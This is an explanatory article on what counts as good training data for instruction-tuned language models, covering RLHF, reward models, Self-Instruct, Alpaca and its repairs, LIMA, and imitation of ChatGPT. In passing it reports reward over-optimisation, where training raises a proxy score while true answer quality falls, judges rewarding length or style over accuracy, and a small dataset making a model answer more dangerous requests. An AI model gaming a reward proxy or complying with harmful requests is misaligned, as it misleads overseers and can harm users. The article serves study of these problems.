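# What counts as good data for instruction-tuned language models

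## What are instruction tuning and preference data, and where is "good" decided?

A large language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. To turn one into a chat assistant, developers train it first on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and then on a far smaller set of examples of how an assistant should answer. This second round is called post-training. Its examples are mainly answers for the model to imitate and judgements about which of two answers is better. Researchers and companies often call such examples "good" or "high-quality" data, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

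### From base model to assistant

The first round consists of next-token prediction, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, write the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a text $s$ of $k$ tokens as a product:

$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

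Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the training text, which means raising the probability that the model gives to text people wrote. A model with only this training is called a *base model*.

A base model can know a lot and still be a poor assistant, because continuing a text is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. In a real case he shows, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an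 assistant built on the same family of models, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, produces most of that change. Each training example, or *demonstration*, pairs an instruction $x$ with an answer $y$ to imitate. The loss is the same as before, except that developers leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

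The model therefore learns to produce answers but gets no practice producing questions. Special markers show where the user's turn and the answer end, and the model learns to stop by learning to predict the marker that closes the answer. Each token in the answer gives the model one prediction to learn from, so a 300-token answer provides 300 times as many as a one-token answer. The loss measures only how closely the model's predictions match the demonstration, so the model is trained to reproduce a confident mistake just as much as a correct statement.

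Either people or another model, called the *teacher model*, can write the demonstrations. Anything a model writes for the dataset, including instructions and labels, is *synthetic data*. Developers have come to rely on it much more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers by hired writers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. Tülu 3, from 2024, used roughly a million examples, most of them synthetic. Much of the open work on data quality started from Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of 52,000 examples.

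### Preference pairs and the reward model

Good demonstrations are expensive and slow to write, and for matters such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The second kind of data therefore consists of *preference pairs*, each containing two answers to one instruction and a label for the better one.

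Their example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. It was correct, while the first was out of date, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the preference.

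To learn from many such labels, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, $r$. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

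Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that A wins a comparison is about 73%. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

To make a *reward model*, developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. They train the model to make the observed labels probable, with a loss of $-\log P$ for each pair. In the example, a label for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a label for B gives a loss of 1.31, so a label for B changes the two scores much more. Ouyang and colleagues collected labels faster by having people rank between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

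Bradley–Terry puts all answers to an instruction on one scale. If two labellers disagree because they want different things from an assistant, a single reward model cannot represent that difference and treats it as noise around a common score.

### What developers do with the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates $n$ answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets $n$ at 1,024, which shows that $n$ can be large, but generating that many answers to every question takes a lot of computation.

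Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely at the first attempt. Write $\pi$ for the model in training, seen as a distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the instruction-tuned model it started from. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

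The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes drift from the starting model. It averages, over answers drawn from $\pi$, the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its original probability. An answer ten times as likely as before contributes $\log 10$, or 2.3. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this subtracts 0.23 reward points, which the answer's reward must offset. Developers need a penalty of this kind because the reward model is imperfect, and unrestricted training will lead the model to answers that the reward model overrates.

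Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's.

By September 2026, when Lambert last revised his book, leading recipes went well beyond these steps. They run many rounds, add rewards for answers that a program can check, and sometimes train several specialist models and teach their skills to a final one. Instruction tuning remains the usual starting point.

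Whatever the training method, the common measure of improvement on open-ended requests is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred to a reference model's answer. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt. A win rate therefore means little unless the reference model and its set-up are specified. The comparisons can be made by people or by an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two.

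Rewards, win rates and judges' scores are all *proxy metrics*, measurable quantities that developers use in place of the behaviour they want. *Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising the proxy after the true quality of answers has begun to fall. Dubois and colleagues observed it with human labels, as win rates rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task. An over-optimised model may score very well on the proxy even with new examples, because the fault is in the proxy itself. A common cause is *length bias*, the tendency of a judge or reward model to prefer longer answers regardless of their content.

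### Where somebody decides

People decide what counts as a good answer at several points in the process, and none of the formulas defines it. InstructGPT is a useful example because its developers described their choices in unusual detail.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their instructions from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, with a limit of 200 per user. Over 96% of the data was in English, and almost half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate some text, such as a story. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the public collections' focus on classification and question answering, which made up only about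 18% of what customers wanted. That is plausible, but the test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, and a test made of classification tasks might have given a different result.

About 40 contractors then wrote answers to the prompts. OpenAI had hired them after testing their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful output. Because customers had written the prompts, the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted from the prompt alone, and according to the paper they may sometimes have guessed wrong.

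Filtering also helps decide what counts as good data. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information, and told labellers to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. The remaining training data therefore has few examples of how to handle muddled requests, which real users often send.

Labellers comparing pairs of answers sometimes had to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a helpful answer to a dangerous question may be a harmful one. They put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Even under the same ranking, any two labellers who produced the training data chose the same answer only 72.6% of the time. A reward model that matched one labeller perfectly would therefore still differ from another on more than a quarter of the pairs.

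Last, someone chooses the evaluator. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on their own contractors, checked the result with a second group who had produced no training data, and acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people". When the judge is an LLM, whoever writes its prompt makes this decision. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers from 1 to 10 and told it not to reward length or polish where the task did not call for them. Without that instruction, the judge might well have ranked the same answers differently.

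### Three senses of "good data"

These decisions involve three different properties of a training example. *Rated quality* is how good the example looks to a person or model that grades it, which they can judge by reading it. *Training utility* is how much the example improves a model trained on it, by a stated measure, and finding this out requires a training run. The third property is whether the example shows the *intended behaviour*, meaning what the developers want the finished assistant to do. Judging this requires a decision about what the assistant is for.

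Necula and colleagues set out to measure utility because the phrase "data quality" is usually left vague. They scored the examples in two instruction datasets on four simple properties. For each property, they split the data into low, middle and high thirds with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each third, which came to 48 training runs across the two datasets and two base models. The property that best predicted utility was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. In one dataset, the typical answer was nine tokens long in the top third and one token long in the rest. A one-token answer such as "Positive" can be the perfect reply to a question about the mood of a review, and any grader should give it full marks, but it gives the model very little to learn from.

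The phrase "by a stated measure" matters because measures can disagree. In the same experiments, the thirds mostly separated on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, but the judge's scores for them overlapped heavily. The runs used a tenth of the training data and a single random seed, so they are better evidence about early training than about finished models. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found a sharper disagreement. Their instruction-tuned models began to do worse on held-out demonstrations after one pass through the data, yet further passes raised both the reward score and people's ratings. They trained for sixteen passes and chose the final model by its reward score.

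An invented example shows that the three properties don't always occur together. The instruction is "How many moons does Mars have?" Answer A is "Two, Phobos and Deimos." Answer B gives the same number and names and adds that Asaph Hall discovered both in 1877, but it swaps their orbital times, saying that Phobos circles the planet in about thirty hours and Deimos in under eight.

A grader in a hurry will probably prefer B, which looks more helpful and better informed, so B has the higher rated quality until someone checks the orbits. As a demonstration, B also has many more tokens to learn from. Training on it might well improve a model's predictions of long reference answers more than training on A would, yet leave the model's score on a test of facts unchanged or slightly worse. Nobody can tell whether this would happen just by looking at the two answers. If quality means fit with the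 intended behaviour, a developer who wants short, accurate replies should choose A. One who is building an astronomy tutor may want neither answer as written, and would do better to correct B than to discard it.

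## How was Alpaca's training data made, and what did it teach the model?

In March 2023, a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a small chat model that others could rebuild for about $600, along with the 52,000 demonstrations used to train it. A language model had written nearly all of them. Three months earlier, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had described the method that made this possible, and Alpaca's data is easiest to understand as a cheaper version of that paper's data.

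### Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example, and used GPT-3 to generate the rest. GPT-3 was a base model, so they gave it an unfinished list of tasks to continue. A typical prompt opened with "Come up with a series of tasks:", listed eight existing instructions by number, and ended with "Task 9:". Six of the eight came from the handwritten tasks, and two came from GPT-3's earlier output to add variety.

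Next, GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small fixed set of possible answers, and everything else. It then wrote an answer for each instruction and, where the task needed one, an input such as a review to classify. For most tasks it wrote the input first, but with classification tasks this order produced lopsided data. For example, given an instruction about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a sentence with no errors. For those tasks, the researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

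The last step was filtering. To keep the instructions varied, Wang and colleagues admitted a new one only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. In its usual balanced form, for texts $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths in words and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sea" share six words out of six and seven, which gives 12/13, or 0.92, so the filter would reject the second. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first and scores 0.17. It would pass, although it asks for the same thing.

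Other rules removed instructions that contained words such as "image" or "graph", examples that gave different answers to the same input, and answers that just repeated the input. None of the rules checked whether an answer was true.

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and only 54% of the examples were right in every part. The dataset is poor by rated quality, but training GPT-3 on it raised the model's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 language tasks it had not trained on. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. These are ROUGE-L scores against reference answers, on a scale of 100.

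Wang and colleagues explain why the faulty examples were still useful by noting that most had the right format or were partly right. GPT-3's weakness before instruction tuning also helps to explain this. It tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and run on past the end of an answer, and a model can learn when to stop even from a wrong answer, if that answer ends in the right place.

The team also tested what would improve the data. Adding examples helped up to about 16,000 instructions, but beyond that, people's ratings of the trained model hardly rose. Better answers helped more. The researchers had text-davinci-003, a newer and stronger InstructGPT model, rewrite every answer, and GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better than GPT-3 trained on its own answers.

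### Alpaca's changes

*Alpaca*, the announcement of the model by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, describes a recipe that uses the stronger model from the start. They kept the 175 seeds, but text-davinci-003 wrote both the instructions and the answers. Stanford's code repository lists the other changes. A new prompt described what a good instruction should look like. Each request produced 20 instructions, which cut the cost considerably. The team stopped treating classification tasks separately and generated one example per instruction instead of the two or three that Wang and colleagues had generated. The dataset cost less than $500, or about one cent per example.

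To simplify the pipeline, the team dropped the safeguard against lopsided labels. This may have made the data worse, although a better teacher may have needed the safeguard less. The change of teacher matters more. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 learned from its own output, so the training could mostly bring out abilities it already had. Alpaca learned from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, with the help of paid writers and labellers. Human judgement therefore shaped Alpaca's data far beyond the 175 seeds.

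The student model was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Training took three hours on eight data-centre graphics processors and cost less than $100. The often-quoted total of $600 excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA and what OpenAI spent on the teacher model.

### The test against the teacher

To evaluate Alpaca, five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each one. The instructions came from a test set that Wang and colleagues had written for practical uses such as email and social media. The students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

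If the 179 comparisons were independent, the margin of error on Alpaca's win rate is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 43% and 58%. The near tie all but rules out the possibility that people preferred the teacher's answers three times in four, but it is far from enough to show that the two models were equally good, even on these instructions.

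Blinding kept the students from openly favouring their own model, but they had still built it, and five members of one research project are a narrow sample of users. Raters making a quick choice can also miss a false statement in a fluent answer. The test instructions may also have helped Alpaca, because the same people wrote them and the seeds. Wang and colleagues found an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34 between a seed and the closest test instruction, compared with 0.21 for their other, more academic test.

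Judgements on this test set are noisy. Two of the Self-Instruct researchers agreed on standards beforehand, then rated answers to its 252 instructions on a four-level scale. Their ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Taori and colleagues rightly called their own evaluation preliminary and conceded that it might be limited in scale and diversity.

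### What Alpaca learned

The clearest trait Alpaca picked up from its teacher model, text-davinci-003, was brevity. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and they attributed this to text-davinci-003's own short answers. The answers in the dataset average 44 words, and Alpaca learned to be terse from them, although its developers had not set out to build a terse assistant.

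Alpaca's errors are harder to trace. It gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca hallucinated, or made up facts, often "even compared to text-davinci-003", the model that generated its training data. Copying that model cannot by itself explain why Alpaca did worse. They thought Alpaca's faults probably came from both LLaMA and the instruction data. Alpaca could also write convincing misinformation on request. Stanford later closed the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

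The team barred commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence did not allow it, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. Better answers in the dataset would not have removed the two legal obstacles. But researchers could use the data freely, and they soon began to fix it.

### Repairing individual examples

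More data of the same kind seemed unlikely to help. Self-Instruct's gains had levelled off well before 52,000 instructions. Dubois and colleagues later collected human comparisons for AlpacaFarm, their simulator of human feedback, and found that a model trained on 52,000 examples had a win rate of 40.7%, compared with 44.3% for one trained on 10,000. They considered the difference too small to mean that the larger set was much worse.

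AlpacaDataCleaned was a volunteer project, started by Gene Ruebsamen, to fix broken examples in a dataset assumed to be basically sound. It began on 21 March 2023, within days of Alpaca's release, and eleven contributors made 175 rounds of changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects. They corrected some examples by hand and others with rules that searched for patterns in the text, but they corrected the dataset only partially.

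Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, looked more closely at what had needed fixing. They took 300 Alpaca examples that no longer appeared in the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar example that did. Three of the researchers then judged the pairs without knowing which example came from which version. They recorded an error only when all three agreed, after discussion, that one example was clearly preferable because the other was faulty. They sorted the 146 faulty examples into categories of their own:

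| Category | Examples | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 77 | A leftover "no input" marker, or an answer that repeats the instruction |
| Needs images or tools | 29 | A request to summarise a newspaper article, with only its web address |
| Facts and arithmetic | 14 | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 given as 6.4, when it is 6.8 |
| Incorrect output | 13 | A three-letter abbreviation where the instruction asks for two letters |
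| Underspecified input | 13 | Ten fruits to sort into three categories that nobody has named |

These proportions cover only examples that the volunteers had already changed or removed, so they don't show how common each fault is in the whole dataset. A stray marker is merely untidy, but the newspaper example gives a model practice in making things up, because text-davinci-003 could not open the link and wrote a summary anyway. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should respond to underspecified requests by asking for the missing information, which is as much a view about how an assistant should behave as a finding about data. They report substantial disagreement over what counted as an error, even among annotators of similar background.

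They also tried to find the errors automatically. Their best method ranked examples by how improbable the answer's words were under a model during training, on the assumption that wrong answers would be less probable. On the Alpaca examples, it achieved an average precision of 55.4%, against 45.1% for a random ranking. On noise, the largest category, it scored 49.8% against 48.4%. The small difference makes sense because an answer that copies the instruction is easy to predict. People still had to read the examples to do this kind of cleaning.

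For *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), seventeen language experts read 6,000 examples chosen at random, a more representative sample of the dataset. They first set aside 1,088 examples they considered unsuitable for revision. About 450 of these lacked a key part. For example, an instruction might ask for a title for an article but include only a placeholder where the article should be. The experts revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,900 or so, or 46.8%, and the work took 129 person-days.

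That figure depends heavily on the scoring scheme. Answers could earn up to 80 points for being safe, correct, relevant, complete and readable. The last 20 were for rich detail and a warm, personal tone, and the experts had to keep revising until an example reached 95. A correct and complete but plain answer therefore counted as deficient. The experts mainly added explanation, background or further angles in 43.7% of the revised answers, and mainly changed layout or tone in another 23.3%. They mainly corrected facts, sums or common-sense mistakes in only 6.7%, roughly 150 answers, although some of the broader rewrites may have included corrections as well.

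The experts mostly found examples that lacked detail, whereas the volunteers had mostly found examples that had errors. Adding the experts' revisions to the dataset improved the trained model's win rate by an average of 8.4%. Liu, Tao and colleagues then trained a model, CoachLM, to imitate the experts and used it to revise the rest of the dataset, which lengthened the average answer from 44 words to 143. They preferred this to discarding weak examples, as a filter called AlpaGasus does, because discarding can leave too few examples of some kinds of task.

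### Replacing every answer

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (April 2023), Peng, Li and colleagues assumed that Alpaca's instructions were good enough and that the weakness lay in the model that had answered them. They kept all 52,000 instructions, had GPT-4 write a new answer to each one, and trained LLaMA 7B on the same schedule as Alpaca. The resulting dataset is usually called Alpaca-GPT4. Because the base model, instructions and schedule stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the answers unusually well. However, the faulty instructions remained, so GPT-4 still had to answer some that referred to missing photographs.

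Peng and colleagues used the same 252 test instructions as Wang and colleagues and recruited judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. On helpfulness, the model trained on GPT-4's answers won 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca won 19.74%; the rest were ties. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, and Alpaca was slightly ahead. People therefore judged the model trained on the much more capable teacher's answers to be more helpful but no more truthful. GPT-4's answers were also longer than text-davinci-003's, and it is unclear from the votes how much of the gain in helpfulness came from length alone.

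The same judges rated the new model about level with GPT-4, a result as favourable to the student model as Alpaca's 90 to 89. In a second test, GPT-4 judged answers to 80 other questions. The new model beat even a 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca but scored below GPT-4. Because GPT-4 was also the new model's teacher, it may well have favoured answers that resembled its own.

The ranking reversed on a third test, in which Peng and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare answers to about 9,000 instructions with reference answers. Alpaca had the highest average, ahead of both the new model and GPT-4. They suggest this is because the other two added words to make their replies more conversational. If the reference is the single word "positive", an answer of "Positive" scores 1, while "The sentiment of this review is positive" scores 0.25. Where the reference was longer than four words, the new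 model and GPT-4 scored higher than Alpaca. Alpaca's reply would be easier to use in a program that expects a one-word label, though few people would conclude that Alpaca was a better assistant than GPT-4.

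## Does instruction tuning teach knowledge or only a way of answering?

Peng and colleagues trained a model on GPT-4's answers. People found it more helpful than Alpaca, but no more truthful. Perhaps demonstrations mostly teach a model how to present what it already knows. If so, developers should look for demonstrations with a consistent tone and layout, and a few false statements among them will do little harm. But if models also learn facts and skills from demonstrations, errors matter much more, and more data should keep helping.

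### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the term *superficial alignment hypothesis* for the idea that demonstrations mainly teach presentation. They hypothesized that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the first round of training on raw text, and that alignment, their term for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write in many formats, from forum quarrels to news reports, and on this view post-training mostly selects the format of a helpful assistant.

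Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is mostly about style, a small set of examples should be enough for it. The converse does not follow, because a thousand examples could be enough to teach a style even if ten thousand more would make the model better at arithmetic. A good chatbot trained on a small dataset is therefore evidence that style can be taught with few examples. To find out whether fine-tuning adds ability, researchers have to test abilities directly.

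The LIMA dataset has 1,000 demonstrations, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of these demonstrations, 750 came from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Zhou and colleagues describe the other 250 as written by hand, although they wrote only 200 themselves. They took the remaining 50 from Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, and edited some to match their own.

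LIMA took the highest-scoring Stack Exchange questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. It excluded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. To keep the topics varied, it sampled across many sites and wikiHow categories. The answers written for the dataset kept a consistent tone and often acknowledged the question first. Most of these rules concern form, and the accuracy of the web answers depended on readers' votes and the sites' moderators.

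The trained model, also called LIMA, started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Crowdworkers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 instructions, most written by the researchers. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca trained from the same base model on 52 times as many examples, a result that is hard to explain by anything except the data.

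A smaller experiment is even stronger evidence that a model needs few examples to learn a style. LIMA was trained only on single-turn conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they retrained it with 30 multi-turn dialogues added, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model how conversations work, so it had presumably learned that in pretraining.

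The human study, however, measured preference, not accuracy. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, LIMA correctly named Neil Armstrong as the first person to step onto the Moon, but later wrote a fluent essay about the 1969 landing in which Buzz Aldrin steps onto the surface before him.

The researchers also varied the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange data raised the average grade by half a point. The filter used votes, length and voice together, so the gain may have little to do with correctness. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not raise the grades. This is good evidence that more examples of this kind do not make answers look more helpful, but little evidence about skills the test did not measure.

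### Copying ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, several groups had reported that a small model trained on a commercial model's outputs could nearly match it. Alpaca had tied with the model that generated its training data, and Vicuna's developers claimed that their model, also based on LLaMA, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that many people in the technology industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage, since anyone could copy those models cheaply.

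Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models to imitate ChatGPT. They took three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion), and trained them on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 instructions, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

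The raters were responding to a manner that the copies had learned very well:

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

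The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it shows roughly the best that a copy could achieve. An answer can have all these traits and still be false. In one example, a user asks how a family of reinforcement learning methods improves on an older one. The best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. The researchers had left coding out of the human test because crowdworkers could not check it reliably.

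Results on automatic tests were very different. Gudibande and colleagues used exam questions from many subjects, short programming problems, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. On all three, copies trained on the broad mix of conversations did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. More data did not help, but a larger base model did. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

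Format may account for part of that drop, because the test counts only exact matches with a short reference answer, and training on conversations teaches a model to write longer answers. Training on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, instead of on conversations, raised the same base model's score from 20 to 27. Those questions probably did not cover most of the facts in the test, so the model more likely learned to answer with facts it already had. Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view of fine-tuning in general, as a cheap way to train a model to extract its own knowledge, and they advise developers of open models to focus on better base models.

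The results are strong evidence that style is easy to copy and that raters can mistake it for competence. They also show that broad chat data added little ability to base models that were weak compared with ChatGPT. Targeted data did produce a gain, so that conclusion may not apply to all fine-tuning.

### Skills and facts that improve with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples of a single task, such as mathematics, coding or questions that take two steps to answer. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

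$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8. Each further gain requires more data than the one before, but the score keeps rising past a thousand examples.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the Llama 3 models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold for style but not for mathematics. Still, better scores don't prove that the models acquired a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

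They also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples directly with 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the test problems when trained on LIMA's data and 46.5% when trained on the maths data. GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, nevertheless preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. Its preference was clearly based on something other than mathematical accuracy. The same judge did favour the more accurate model on the two-step questions, so the problem does not affect every task equally.

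To test whether fine-tuning can add facts, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They trained the model on a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and tested it on a harder one, such as who that artist's father is. The base model's score on the harder questions rose from 12 to 37. A version that had first practised two-step reasoning on older material rose from 27 to 55. The models had therefore learned usable facts from fine-tuning, but they still made up details about the events. Putting the relevant event in the prompt worked better for the practised version, which then scored 71. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises other studies in which forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning made its hallucinations worse.

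In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that instruction tuning fails to improve knowledge or skills. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, models learned little beyond how to open an answer and which stylistic words to use. Training all the weights damaged the models' knowledge and increased hallucination, because the models copied details from training examples that resembled the question. The results probably differ because Ghosh and colleagues studied open-source instruction datasets, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues gave their models up to thousands of examples of one task.

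Even for reasoning, the number of examples a model needs depends on what it learned earlier. In *LIMO* (2025), a few hundred carefully chosen examples with detailed solutions were enough to elicit competition-level mathematics. *LIMO* attributes this to the base model already having rich mathematical knowledge, which the examples showed it how to use in extended reasoning. If that is right, a small dataset can elicit difficult skills as well as a style, but only if pretraining has prepared the model for them.

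### Two ways to define "superficial"

Much of this dispute turns on what counts as superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined it by where the change takes place inside a model. Most of a model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. The final layer, a matrix $W$, then turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all the other layers of Llama 2 and trained only a correction to the last one:

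$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to make the predictions as close as possible to those of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's finished assistant. This correction can change which words the model picks but not how it processes the preceding text, so they counted whatever it recovered as superficial.

The correction recovered all of the assistant's gains in avoiding harmful and toxic answers, an average of 78% of its gains in truthfulness and 58% of its gains on GSM8K. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the assistant. One problem asked for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model added up the prices per dozen. With the correction, it used a new layout that brought it most of the way to the answer. It began with "To find the total cost" and worked out $204, $160 and $330 correctly, but then added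 them up to $894 instead of $694.

In the same experiments, LIMA's data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K only to 5.8% and increased the share of harmful answers to dangerous requests from 66% to 84%. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples show the assistant refusing all or part of a request. A small dataset can teach a style quickly, but if that style is to answer whatever the user asks, the model may learn to answer requests it should refuse.

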